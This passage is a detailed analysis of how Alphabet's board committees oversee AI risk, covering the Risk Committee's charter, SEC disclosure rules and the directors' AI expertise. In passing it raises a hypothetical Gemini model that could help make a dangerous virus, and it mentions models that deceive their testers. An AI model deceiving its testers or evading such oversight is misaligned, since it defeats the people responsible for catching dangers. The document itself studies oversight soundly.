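Feldman then said that one programme, which centralised Alphabet's regulatory work, had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. Spread evenly over ten years, the new commitment comes to $50 million a year, less than Alphabet spent on that programme alone in 2024. Feldman expected the company to spend the money much faster, but did not promise that it would. By the end of the hearing, both sides agreed with Lin that the committee was the more important part of the deal.

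Her hardest question was how the committee would help. The settlement seemed designed to make sure that directors heard about red flags, but the shareholders had alleged that directors repeatedly heard about them and ignored them because insiders controlled the board.

Scott+Scott's written answer, in *Plaintiffs' Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), was thin. It said that direct and regular oversight would help the board "engage with any future red flags". Patrick Coughlin, the firm's lead lawyer, gave a better answer at the hearing. He said the minutes showed that directors were told of problems and nothing changed afterwards, but that many other problems had never reached the board. A committee with clear responsibility could at least help with those. Lin accepted this. She thought the committee "advances the ball" on insider control without confronting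 it directly, and found it hard to imagine a reform that would do so.

Her question applies just as well to AI. Another committee could make a large difference if it asks for Google DeepMind test results that do not otherwise reach the directors, but will achieve much less if the directors already see the results and defer to Page, Brin and Pichai. All three were defendants in the suit, as were six of the seven independent directors, including Ferguson and Washington, who are now two of the Risk Committee's three members. Chávez, who joined the board after the pension funds sued, is the only current director they did not name. Being a defendant in a case that settled proves nothing about a director's conduct, but the settlement changed the board's structure and left these directors in place.

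### Who oversees what now

Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement describes the division of risk oversight as follows. The links to AI are inferences from the statement's wording, except where Alphabet states them.

- **The full board** oversees risks from business strategy, product innovation, policy matters, and significant litigation and regulation. It also oversees data privacy, which Alphabet treats as including cybersecurity. In its response to a 2026 shareholder proposal, the company added the strategic, execution and human rights risks of AI.
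- **The Audit Committee** oversees financial risks and the reliability, continuity and capacity of the company's infrastructure. That would include the financial risk of building too many data centres for AI, or an AI failure that took Google's services offline.
- **The Risk Committee** oversees principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with the law. AI statutes such as California's SB 53 fall here.
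- **The Compensation Committee** oversees the risks that pay and incentive plans create. If executives' bonuses rewarded early releases and ignored safety, this committee would be the one to notice. Under its charter, which the board last revised in January 2026, it also sets performance goals for senior management.
- **The Governance Committee** oversees the board's own effectiveness. It would consider whether the board needed a director with experience in AI safety.

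The Executive Committee has no assigned role in risk oversight, but it exists to help with certain high-level business and strategic matters, which could include AI.

Responsibilities for AI risk overlap more than this division suggests. For example, the Audit Committee's charter still requires it to discuss Alphabet's "major risk exposures" with management, a phrase broad enough to cover almost any risk. The narrower list of financial and infrastructure risks appears later in the charter. A manager who found a problem with an AI model could therefore justify reporting it to any of three bodies.

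### The clause that limits the Risk Committee

Under its charter, the Risk Committee is not responsible for any risk or compliance matter "for which other Board committees or the Board provide direct oversight". This makes overlap a bigger problem than it would be if each body had to treat a risk as its own until another had dealt with it.

Such a clause is ordinarily meant to stop two groups of directors from doing the same work. Its effect depends on what counts as "direct oversight", which the charter does not define. The full board is ultimately responsible for every risk at Alphabet, including those it delegates. If that responsibility counted as direct oversight, the clause would leave the committee with nothing to do. The most sensible reading is that the clause excludes the risks that the full board handles itself.

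On that reading, Alphabet's statements place much of AI risk outside the committee's remit. If the full board directly oversees the strategic, execution and human rights risks of AI, the committee would oversee the legal, policy, reputational and remaining operational risks. A lawsuit over defamatory output from Gemini would go to the committee, as would compliance with the EU's AI Act. A decision to give a model more autonomy would probably count as strategy and go to the board.

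Even this division is unclear. The full board's list includes "policy matters" and "significant litigation and regulatory exposures", which are close to the committee's main subjects. The committee would oversee legal risks only until they became significant if the clause were read strictly. That would defeat the point of the settlement, and the directors presumably don't apply the clause that way. But if it can't be read strictly for antitrust, its meaning for AI is also guesswork.

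Alphabet has also told shareholders that the Risk Committee covers AI risks "as needed". This is consistent with the committee's charter, which excludes certain risks from its responsibilities but does not bar it from discussing them. The committee may take up any subject that it or the board thinks it should address, and it has full access to the company's records. It may also set up subcommittees, so it could create one for AI without amending its charter.

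The duty is weak because it applies only "as needed", which requires somebody to decide that there is a need, and directors can do that only for dangers they have heard of. Boeing's Audit Committee had similar discretion but never used it to discuss the safety of the 737 MAX before the planes were grounded. Alphabet's oversight is stronger in one respect, because the company says its full board regularly discusses AI. But the answer to the first question on the Boeing checklist is still no, because no committee charter mentions the safety of Alphabet's AI models.

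### The same three directors on both committees

The Audit Committee and the Risk Committee have the same three members and the same chair, which weakens the main argument for separating them. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* that a separate risk committee should help directors avoid dividing their attention between financial oversight and compliance. Coughlin similarly said at the hearing that an audit committee naturally worries most about the numbers.

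The change has probably added to their workload. Each charter requires at least four meetings a year, and the Audit Committee has recently met far more often than that. It must review every quarterly earnings announcement and supervise the outside auditors, and missing either duty would cause immediate trouble. AI risk has no comparable deadline, so it is the easiest subject to postpone when the three members run short of time.

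Separate agendas do help, because compliance now has its own meetings and can no longer be left until the end of a long discussion of the accounts. Shared membership also reduces the risk that neither committee will deal with a problem. If an AI failure threatened both Google's infrastructure and its reputation, nobody would need to relay the information from one committee to the other.

Because the same three directors sit on both committees, the second committee does not provide a second opinion. If they accept management's assurance in the Audit Committee that its internal controls over model testing are sound, they are unlikely to doubt it when they meet as the Risk Committee. Two or three different members on one of the committees would give the board a better chance of catching any mistake in that assurance. The charters let the board change the membership of either committee at any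 time, but Alphabet would have to find the new members among its four other independent directors or recruit new directors.

### Example: a dangerous capability in a Gemini model

Suppose Google DeepMind's testers discover, two weeks before a planned release, that a new Gemini model can guide a person with basic training through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been harmed, and the company has broken no law. Based only on the committee charters and the proxy statement, which directors would hear about it?

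The Audit Committee is the least likely to receive the finding, which has little to do with the accounts or the reliability of Google's infrastructure. However, a manager could call it a major risk exposure and report it to that committee.

The Risk Committee is the most natural one to alert, since releasing such a model would threaten Alphabet's reputation and perhaps its operations. Managers with authority over these risks may contact the committee directly at any time. The manager most likely to do so is Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, who oversees the teams for responsible AI development and co-chairs the Trust and Compliance Council. But the committee must review risks only "periodically" and meet at least four times a year, so its next meeting could easily fall after the release.

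By Alphabet's own account, the finding more likely falls to the full board, because it concerns product innovation and the execution of the company's AI strategy. If so, the exclusion clause would relieve the Risk Committee of responsibility for it. But neither the proxy statement nor the charters require such a finding to go to the board before the model is released.

So either the Risk Committee or the full board ought to hear about the virus, but management is not obliged to tell either of them. Managers may follow stricter internal rules, and in a case this serious Pichai would probably call the directors even if no document required it. The absence of a rule would matter most for a less dramatic result, such as a model that gives useful but incomplete help.

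The answer would be clearer if the facts were slightly different. If Google had promised in its SB 53 framework to add certain safeguards before releasing such a model, and managers proposed to release it without them, the Risk Committee would be responsible, because its charter has it oversee how the company prevents and responds to its principal compliance risks. If the model disrupted Google's data centres during testing, the Audit Committee would be responsible for the resulting threat to business continuity.

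Responsibility is even less clear if a tester believes that managers are hiding the result. The Audit Committee oversees an anonymous channel for employees, but that channel is for complaints about accounting, auditing and internal controls. The tester's complaint might instead reach directors through the channel that SB 53 requires, but neither charter assigns those reports to a committee.

Adding one sentence to the Risk Committee's charter could largely settle which committees are responsible for AI risk. It would require management to tell the committee, before release, about any model that crosses a stated danger threshold, whether or not the full board also oversees AI.

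### Changes since June 2026

There is no known change to either committee's charter or membership since the annual meeting in June 2026. In July, the Audit Committee's web page still listed Ferguson, Chávez and Washington, above a charter dated 22 October 2025. Each committee must review its charter at least once a year, so both reviews were due by 22 October 2026, though they may not have led to any amendments.

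The White House Accord calls for an independent committee to oversee the new safety controls, which gives the board a reason to reconsider which committees are responsible for AI risk. The Risk Committee could oversee the controls, since all its members must be independent. But if the board chooses it, the directors should amend the exclusion clause at the same time. Otherwise, the committee would receive the auditors' reports on AI but could still say that AI is the full board's responsibility.

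## What Alphabet tells shareholders about AI briefings to the board

Alphabet tells shareholders that its full board regularly discusses AI strategy. It does not disclose how often the directors discuss AI risk, who briefs them or whether they see the results of safety tests. In 2024, it gave more detail, describing regular reports on AI to both the board and a committee. US securities rules allow companies to describe in general terms how directors oversee AI, but require a specific description of how they oversee cybersecurity.

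### How the wording has changed

Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement, *Schedule 14A*, gives the fullest account of these briefings. According to the statement, senior managers reported regularly on AI to the full board and, separately, to the Audit and Compliance Committee, which also gave the board its own updates. Management's reports to the committee covered new AI technology, its use in products, and related business plans.

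Alphabet also told shareholders that the managers who briefed the directors worked every day on implementing its AI Principles, the ethical guidelines it first published in 2018. It did not identify any of them, and its later descriptions of who briefs the directors have been even less specific.

A year later, Hennessy no longer mentioned regular reports in his letter at the front of Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025). He wrote that the board worked with management on AI governance, including "rigorous risk assessments". Alphabet removed a passage on responsible AI from its summary of board oversight and referred readers to a Google web page instead. It also cut similar passages on human rights, sustainability and privacy, so it was probably shortening the document rather than hiding its AI reporting in particular.

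Alphabet added one relevant sentence in 2025, saying that the board regularly reviews risks that a committee has assessed and passed up to it. This would apply to AI as to any other risk, but only after a committee had decided that a problem was serious enough to pass up.

In 2024 Alphabet told shareholders that regular reports and discussions kept the board involved in the company's plans for AI, "as well as any issues that may arise" that could affect its exposure to risk. The equivalent sentence in its 2026 reply to a shareholder proposal on AI oversight covers only strategies and plans. Alphabet still says that the full board oversees AI risk effectively, but the evidence it offers is that the board discusses AI strategy.

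The 2026 reply also doesn't mention regular AI reports like those managers used to send to the Audit and Compliance Committee. The new Risk Committee receives regular updates on legal, regulatory and operational risks, and deals with AI "as needed".

In its 2024 and 2025 biographies of Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, Alphabet told shareholders that he co-chaired Google's AI Responsibility Council. The 2026 biography omits the council but adds responsible AI development to the work of his teams. Alphabet does not explain whether the council has closed, changed its name or has a different chair.

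The other change is that Alphabet, in replying to a 2026 proposal on misinformation, disclosed that some of the internal committees overseeing AI risk include directors. This is an improvement, but Alphabet didn't name the committees or the directors. It was presumably referring to the AGI Futures Council, an advisory group whose members include senior managers and directors.

Shareholders cannot tell whether the 2024 description is still accurate, particularly as the board has since split up the committee that received managers' reports on AI. The directors do not necessarily hear less about AI than they did in 2024, since managers may be sending the same reports as before, or better ones.

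### What the number of meetings shows

Companies must disclose how often their boards and main committees meet. The figures for the last three years are as follows.

| Body | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Audit Committee (Audit and Compliance Committee until October 2025) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk Committee | – | – | 1 |
| Compensation Committee | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Governance Committee | 4 | 4 | 4 |
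| Executive Committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increase in board and Audit Committee meetings in 2025 may not reflect growing attention to AI. Two other events that year could each account for an extra meeting: Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, and Alphabet settled the antitrust lawsuit that led to the Risk Committee.

Alphabet disclosed that Larry Page attended every regular board meeting in 2024 but missed two special ones, so at most four of that year's six meetings were regular. It did not disclose what the special meetings were about.

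The Risk Committee met only once in 2025, but it existed for only the last ten weeks of the year, so the low count is not evidence of neglect. The 2026 figure will cover a full year, for which the charter requires four meetings, but a count of meetings won't show how long the committee discussed AI or whether it did so at all.

The zero for the Executive Committee could also mislead, because its members, Page, Brin and Pichai, may well talk about AI every week. Informal conversations produce no minutes, so shareholders who used their right to inspect the company's records would probably find no trace of these conversations.

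Directors can also act without meeting if every member signs a written consent, which records the decision but doesn't require any discussion. The Audit Committee acted this way eight times in 2025 and the Compensation Committee eighteen times.

The independent directors meet without management or the founders in connection with each regular board meeting. This would be a natural time to discuss whether Google is releasing models too quickly. Nobody from Google DeepMind would be there to inform them, so the value of the discussion depends on what the directors have already heard.

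### The annual risk assessment and director education

The most specific process that Alphabet describes is a company-wide risk assessment. Management carries it out every year to show the board and its committees what the critical risks are and how management is dealing with them. The proxy statements for 2024, 2025 and 2026 describe the assessment in identical words, so shareholders cannot learn from them how it has changed as Google's models have become more capable.

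Alphabet does not disclose whether the assessment treats AI as a separate risk or divides it among privacy, legal and reputational risks. If AI risks are divided this way, directors might read about a privacy complaint against Gemini in one chapter and a copyright suit in another, but nothing about a model that can help with cyberattacks.

Directors would also need another way to hear about a model that Google DeepMind tested between assessments. Alphabet calls the assessment one of several reporting processes, so there may be another way, but the proxy statements do not describe one.

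Director education is an even weaker safeguard. Alphabet encourages but does not require its directors to attend education programmes, and it describes their subject as corporate governance. The Governance Committee develops continuing education for the board and could add a course on AI safety, but Alphabet has not told shareholders that the committee has done so.

### What shareholders are not told

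In its descriptions of board oversight, Alphabet leaves out the following:

- **Frequency.** How often AI risk, as distinct from AI strategy, is on the agenda of the board or the Risk Committee, and how long the directors spend on it.
- **Presenters.** Whether the directors hear from the people who test models, or only from Pichai, Walker and other senior executives.
- **Test results.** Whether the directors see the results of dangerous-capability tests, and whether they see them before a release.
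- **Incidents.** Which AI failures managers must report to the directors, and how quickly.
- **Outside experts.** Whether anyone independent of Alphabet briefs the directors on AI, and whether the board has used its power to hire its own advisers for this.
- **Results.** Whether a briefing has ever led the directors to ask for more testing or a change of plan.

Alphabet tells shareholders much more about what management does. In its 2026 proxy statement, it reports that one of its teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its AI systems misbehave. It also says it has partnerships with three outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Shareholders can therefore be fairly confident that the tests take place, but they cannot find out whether any director reads the results.

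Alphabet argued in 2024 that whether a committee's charter mentions a subject does not indicate how much time the committee spends on it. That is a fair point, but it makes the missing information more important, because shareholders then need some other record of what the committee does.

### What securities rules require

Most of these omissions are lawful. Since 2010 the SEC has required companies to describe the extent of their board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board carries out that role. This requirement, Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rules on disclosure outside the financial statements, does not mention AI or most other specific risks. A company can comply by describing in general terms which committees oversee what, as Alphabet does.

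A separate rule prohibits proxy statements from being materially false or misleading, including through omissions. Alphabet does not have to tell shareholders that the board regularly discusses AI strategy, but if it does, it must have a basis for the statement. That requirement is easy to meet because "regularly" could mean every month or every year.

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule specific to cybersecurity, Item 106 of Regulation S-K. It requires companies to describe in every annual report how the board oversees the risk of cyberattacks, identify any committee responsible for the subject, and explain how the directors are informed about it. Companies must also describe management's role and the relevant expertise of the managers involved. If a company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors, it normally has four business days to disclose it.

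The SEC originally proposed that companies also disclose how often their directors discussed cybersecurity. It dropped that requirement from the final rule after critics objected to the level of detail. A similar rule for AI might therefore leave the first gap listed above unfilled.

### How the cybersecurity account compares

Alphabet publishes its account under Item 1C of each annual report. The table compares the account for 2024, the last one before the board split up the old committee, with the material on AI in the 2026 proxy statement.

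| Question | Cybersecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which directors are responsible? | The Audit and Compliance Committee, which reports to the full board as appropriate | The full board, with the Risk Committee involved "as needed" |
| How do they hear about it? | Senior managers regularly discuss risks and trends with the committee | The full board regularly discusses AI strategy |
| What happens after an incident? | Staff log it, a working group reviews serious cases, and managers discuss any material incident with the committee | Not disclosed |
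| Who leads the work? | A vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, among others | Walker oversees the teams for responsible AI development, but Alphabet does not disclose whether he briefs the directors on it |

The cybersecurity account explains how a serious incident is reported, from the engineers who find it to the directors who hear about it, though it isn't very precise and also relies on the word "regularly". Alphabet doesn't tell shareholders how a dangerous test result at Google DeepMind would reach the board.

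In its 2025 proxy statement, Alphabet listed data security among the committee's responsibilities and cybersecurity among the full board's. A year later, after the October 2025 reorganisation, it listed cybersecurity only under the full board. Item 106 requires Alphabet to explain in its annual report how its board now oversees cybersecurity, but no rule requires a similar explanation for AI.

Copying the cybersecurity rule would still not be enough, because it would leave out AI failures that seriously harm the public but are not material to Alphabet's investors.

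### The December 2025 recommendation on AI

The SEC has considered whether to ask companies to disclose more. On 4 December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' interests, recommended new guidance on AI disclosure. The committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee its deployment, if they do. It also wanted them to report AI's material effects on their internal operations and on consumers.

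Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was unenthusiastic about the recommendation. He argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose material developments of any kind, and that the SEC should resist writing a new requirement for each new technology. The SEC must respond publicly to the committee's recommendations but does not have to adopt them, and it has made no known proposal based on this one.

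Adopting the recommendation might not have changed much at Alphabet. It was written for companies in general, most of which use AI rather than build it. Alphabet could probably have met the part about boards by repeating its existing statement that the full board oversees AI. A rule for developers would need to cover the period before deployment, for example by requiring companies to disclose whether directors receive the results of dangerous-capability tests.

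### Reasons for saying little

A company has good reasons not to publish everything its directors hear. Details of a dangerous capability could help criminals, and details of an unreleased model would help competitors. Publication could also make briefings less candid. A safety researcher who expects a presentation to appear in a public filing may leave out the doubts that directors most need to hear, and directors may avoid questions that would look foolish or alarming later.

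These reasons apply much more to the content of a briefing than to its date, its general subject or the presenter's job title. Alphabet already publishes some test results in the technical reports that accompany its models, so it would reveal very little by adding that the Risk Committee had received those results before the release.

The argument from legal exposure is harder to answer. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a derivative suit that shareholder Phil Rosen filed on 11 November 2026. Rosen alleges that Alphabet's leaders let Google train its AI on pirated books and other material without permission while describing the work to investors as "responsible AI". All ten directors are defendants, and one of the three claims is that they broke the federal rules on proxy statements. No court has ruled on the allegations, and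 Alphabet had not responded when the article appeared on 29 November.

A lawyer could conclude that the company should tell shareholders as little as possible. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague corporate optimism, but a specific statement can be proved false. Specific disclosures could also help shareholders show that directors knew about a problem. If Alphabet announced that the Risk Committee reads every report of a serious incident, the committee's members could hardly deny knowing about one.

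But vague wording did not prevent Rosen's suit, which challenges a general assurance. Rijo also reports that the complaint singles out Audit Committee members for their "heightened responsibilities" to identify and reduce risks, so silence about briefings does not protect those directors from being sued. An accurate description of how reports reach the board would also be useful evidence if shareholders sued the directors for breach of their duty of oversight.

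SEC rules also offer a precedent for disclosing that a discussion took place without disclosing what was said. They already require a company's audit committee to state each year whether it has discussed the audited accounts with management and certain required matters with the outside auditors. This statement can become a formality, and the same could happen with AI if managers scheduled short briefings just to report them. Even so, a formal briefing gives directors a chance to ask questions, which they may not otherwise have.

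### A vague disclosure made checkable

In 2026 Alphabet told shareholders that AI strategy is "regularly and extensively covered" at full board meetings. The version below illustrates how Alphabet could make a similar statement checkable. All the facts and figures in it are invented.

> In 2026 the Board discussed AI risk at four of its eight meetings, and the Risk Committee discussed it at all five of its own. The manager responsible for model safety at Google DeepMind briefed the Committee three times, once without the Chief Executive present. Google released two new frontier models during the year, and the Committee received the dangerous-capability results for one before its release and for the other after. Management reported two serious AI incidents to the Committee, each within 72 hours. An outside evaluator briefed the Committee once.

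This would be shorter than Alphabet's current reply to the shareholder proposal, and it contains nothing that would help a criminal or a competitor. Shareholders with a proper purpose could compare it with the committee's minutes and compare one year's figures with the next. They could also see that one model went on sale before the committee had its test results, and ask the directors why.

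## What the directors know about AI

Alphabet's directors know more about computing than most boards, but none has a known record of assessing the dangers of frontier models. Page, Brin and Pichai, who know Google's AI best, are not independent. The three members of the Risk Committee have worked mainly in finance, although one has a doctorate in AI.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A director can know about AI in several ways, and one kind of knowledge is a poor substitute for another.

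- **Building computing systems.** A director who has designed processors or run large software projects can judge whether a technical plan is realistic and what it is likely to cost.
- **Using AI in research or business.** Someone who works with AI tools knows from experience where they help and where they fail.
- **Assessing the dangers of AI models.** This means finding out what a model could do in the wrong hands, or whether it might act against its developers' wishes. The field is young, so few people senior enough to join a large board have worked in it.
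- **Overseeing risk in a large institution.** A former regulator or chief financial officer knows how managers soften bad news before it reaches the top.

Suppose managers tell the Risk Committee that a new Gemini model completed three of ten difficult hacking tasks, and that Google adds safeguards when a model completes five. A former bank regulator would probably ask who chose that limit and whether anyone outside the team had checked the result. A specialist in AI safety would also ask how many attempts the model had at each task and whether the testers gave it the tools a real attacker would use, because the same model might complete six tasks with more attempts and better tools.

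### The directors' records

Most of the facts in this table come from the biographies in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement. A dash means the director has no known record of that kind.

| Director | Building computing systems | Using AI | Assessing AI dangers | Overseeing risk in a large institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Co-founded Google and led its product work | Ran Google as it added AI to its products | – | Chief executive of Google, then Alphabet, 2011–2019 |
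| Brin | Co-founded Google | Works on Google's AI | – | President of Alphabet, 2015–2019 |
| Pichai | Led Chrome, Android and other products | Refocused Google's strategy on AI | – | Chief executive of Google since 2015 |
| Hennessy | Pioneer of processor design; co-founded two chip companies | Advises Stanford's AI institute | – | President of Stanford, 2000–2016 |
| Arnold | – | Uses AI to design enzymes | Signed commitments on AI in protein design | – |
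| Chávez | Technology chief of one software company, co-founder of another | Did doctoral research in AI | – | Chief information officer and chief financial officer at Goldman Sachs |
| Doerr | Studied electrical engineering; invests in technology companies | – | – | – |
| Ferguson | – | – | – | Vice chair of the Federal Reserve; chief executive of TIAA |
| Shriram | Early executive at Netscape; president of a database company | – | – | – |
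| Washington | Oversaw information technology at Gilead Sciences | – | – | Chief financial officer of Gilead, 2008–2019 |

Hennessy won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for computer architecture. He helped to commercialise RISC, an approach that makes processors more efficient by giving them simpler instructions, according to The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*. This should help him judge Alphabet's spending on chips and data centres, but it has little to do with testing a model for dangerous capabilities. His closest formal link to AI is a seat on the advisory council of Stanford's AI institute, which is listed on Stanford HAI's *John Hennessy* page.

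Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the directed evolution of enzymes, in which scientists mutate an enzyme's gene, test the resulting variants and repeat the process with the best ones. She now develops machine-learning methods to guide this process, according to Applied Materials' *Frances H. Arnold, Ph.D*. She is therefore the independent director with the clearest current experience with AI in research.

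Chávez knows more about AI than his official biography suggests. It says his Stanford doctorate is in "medical information sciences" and doesn't mention AI, but Newcomer Pod's *The Goldman Sachs Exec on AI, Wall Street & the Firm* (2026) describes it as an AI doctorate from 1991. In an interview with Scale AI, he recalled joining Stanford's project on AI in medicine in 1985 and soon realising that computers were far too weak for the work.

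He researched Bayesian belief networks, which link facts such as diseases and symptoms by probability. A program can use such a network to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, but exact calculations can take too long to be practical when the network is large. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Randomized Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference* (Chavez and Cooper, 2013), an online copy of work from that period, describes a method that estimates the probability by random sampling and calculates in advance how long this could take.

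Today's language models work very differently, so Chávez can't use this research to judge what a Gemini model can do, but it should help him question the statistics in a test report. He also spent fifteen years at Goldman Sachs, where he helped automate trading. His Newcomer interview covered a trading firm that a faulty bot bankrupted in 40 minutes.

Ferguson and Washington have the strongest records in institutional risk among the independent directors. Ferguson sat on the Federal Reserve's board from 1997 to 2006, then held senior posts at the reinsurer Swiss Re before running TIAA, a large financial services company, for thirteen years. He has a doctorate in economics and a law degree. Washington began as an auditor and held senior finance posts at two software companies before joining Gilead, a drug maker. Neither is known to have a technical background in AI.

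### Arnold's commitments on protein design

Of the board's directors, Arnold comes closest to having a record in AI safety. She signed a statement on the responsible use of AI in protein design, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports that more than 170 scientists signed it in 2024. The signatories agreed to report concerning research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow standard biosecurity screening. Screening matters because someone who used AI to design a toxin might still need to order the DNA to make it.

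The subject is relevant to Google DeepMind because help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers of frontier models. But signing a commitment doesn't involve testing a model. These standards are for scientists who build specialised protein tools, and they don't cover a general-purpose model that deceives its testers or attacks a computer network.

As chief executive, Pichai is responsible for Google's safety work, and Brin may have seen some of it firsthand. Neither is known to have done such work himself, and both have a stake in the results.

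### Knowledge and committee seats

The board's independent scientists, Hennessy and Arnold, make up the Governance Committee, which looks for new directors and needs scientific expertise less than any other committee. Neither sits on the Risk Committee, where Chávez is the only member with a technical background.

A finance background is useful on the committee because much of its work is legal compliance, and a director who has supervised banks should know how to question an institution that prefers to check itself. But all three members may ask similar questions. Adding Arnold would give the committee a member who can discuss biological risks with Google DeepMind's scientists as a peer. She may already attend the committee's meetings, but only members have a duty to prepare for them.

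The founders and Pichai understand AI, but their Executive Committee has no assigned role in overseeing risk, so their influence comes from their votes and, in Pichai's case, his job as CEO. When a technical question comes up at a board meeting, the other directors will naturally look to these three for the answer, even if the question is whether management has made a mistake.

### What the skill categories show

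Alphabet groups its directors' skills under five headings: technology and innovation, finance, global business, nonprofit boards, and leadership. AI appears only in the description of the first, where Alphabet says that directors with a background in technology understand the trends that shape its "AI-first strategy". Risk management also has no heading of its own and is listed under leadership.

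The headings are too broad to be much use. "Technology and innovation" can cover a computer scientist, a venture capitalist or the finance chief of a software company. The text that defines the headings doesn't list which directors have which skills, so shareholders must work this out from the biographies.

Those biographies can overstate or understate what the directors know about AI. Alphabet credits Page, Brin, Pichai, Chávez, Doerr and Washington with in-depth knowledge of the technology sector, but not Hennessy or Arnold, so the phrase seems to mean familiarity with the business rather than technical skill. Only the biographies of Pichai and Arnold mention AI. A shareholder who relied on the biographies would not learn about Chávez's doctorate or Brin's current work.

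Alphabet's governance guidelines list integrity, judgment, business experience and "specific areas of expertise" as criteria for choosing new directors, but don't name the areas. The criteria allow the Governance Committee to look for a specialist in AI safety but don't require it to.

### Whether the expertise is unmatched

Alphabet opposed a 2026 shareholder proposal on AI oversight. It told investors that its board has "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" and "unmatched expertise in technology and risk management", but it did not compare its directors with those of any other company.

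Alphabet's board has a stronger claim to expertise in science than in AI. Few companies have a Turing laureate and a Nobel laureate on the same board, let alone the two founders who built the original product. But at least one independent director elsewhere has a stronger record in AI than any of Alphabet's independent directors. Martha Pollack, a director of IBM, is a computer scientist who used to edit the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

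The claim about risk management is harder to assess. Ferguson's experience is impressive, but large banks and insurers also recruit former regulators and chief executives. Alphabet's board has almost no comparable documented expertise in the risks specific to frontier models.

Alphabet bases its claim first on the "foundational and visionary perspective" of the founders and the chief executive. Their knowledge is good evidence that the board can set an AI strategy but much weaker evidence that it can oversee one, because the independent directors are supposed to check the decisions these same people make.

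### Whether advisers can fill the gap

Many corporate lawyers doubt that boards need an AI specialist. *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, gives several reasons. Few people have both deep AI knowledge and the other qualities a director needs, and those who do may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies. Once a specialist joins, the other directors may defer to that person and stop learning about AI themselves.

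Gesser and colleagues point out that directors can rely on managers and outside experts instead. Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from employees, or from experts the company chose with reasonable care. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's competence. Alphabet's board can also hire outside experts without management's consent.

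On this view, directors mostly need judgment. ECGI's *Boards and AI* supports this with a survey of 263 directors in Latin America and the Caribbean, who rated their boards' readiness to oversee technology and AI well below their boards' general effectiveness. ECGI concludes that the problem lies more in how boards organise their work than in a lack of technical skill. The directors were rating their own boards, though, and overseeing a company that buys AI tools is easier than overseeing one that builds frontier models.

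The main objection is that directors can't ask an adviser about a danger they have never heard of. Those without technical knowledge depend on management to tell them what matters, and the legal protection for relying on a report doesn't help them find out what its author left out.

Boeing's history supports both sides of the debate over whether directors need technical expertise. Its directors didn't need an engineering degree to ask whether larger engines would affect the safety of the 737 MAX, but a director would have needed some technical knowledge to ask whether the new flight software relied on a single sensor.

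For Alphabet, the case for having a director with AI expertise seems stronger than the case for relying on advisers alone. Gesser and colleagues accept that a very small percentage of companies need such a director because AI is so fundamental to them. Alphabet must be one of these companies, since it develops frontier models and puts them into nearly all its products.

A board could also take a middle course by having an independent AI expert report to it regularly, as Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests in a foreword to *Enhancing AI Governance* (Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood). At Alphabet, this expert could read every dangerous-capability result and tell the Risk Committee what management's summary had omitted, without waiting for a director to ask.

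Hassabis could brief the directors too, but he is an Alphabet executive who spent years leading the development of these models. He and Pichai told staff that in his new post he will work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". That makes him a scientific adviser to the chief executive, so the independent directors still have to find their own.

### Research on expert directors

AI experts remain rare on large boards. In 2025, S&P 500 companies disclosed AI expertise for 2.7% of their directors, up from 1.5% in 2021, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a press release from the research group The Conference Board. Over the same period, the figure for technology expertise in general rose from 20% to 51%. Recent recruitment is unlikely to change this quickly. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) found that chief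 executives made up 37% of new S&P 500 directors in 2026, seven points more than the year before.

Tufford and colleagues, writing for the MSCI Institute, studied 14,528 directors at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets. The share of boards with at least one AI expert rose from 15% in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025. But the researchers counted an expert as "integrated" only if that person met four further conditions:

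- independence from management and from any controlling owner
- a shareholding worth at least $150,000, or a company policy that requires directors to own shares
- seats on fewer than four boards
- a leadership role on the board, or a seat on a committee for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

Only 14% of boards had an integrated expert by June 2025. The figure was about 25% in the United States but 11% among communication services companies, Alphabet's sector.

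The researchers identified the experts by having three copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read each director's official biography and vote. The result matched a human check of 254 biographies 97% of the time. But only about 2% of the directors counted as experts, so a method that rejected everybody would have scored about as well.

Judging by the 2026 biographies, Arnold would probably meet all the conditions. Pichai would fail because he isn't independent, and the researchers' method could easily miss Chávez because his biography doesn't mention AI. This may be why their list of companies with two or more integrated experts in June 2025 includes Amazon but not Alphabet. Meeting the condition on shareholdings is also weak evidence of concern for safety. A director with a large stake in Alphabet has a reason to care about its long-term success, but not necessarily to delay a profitable model.

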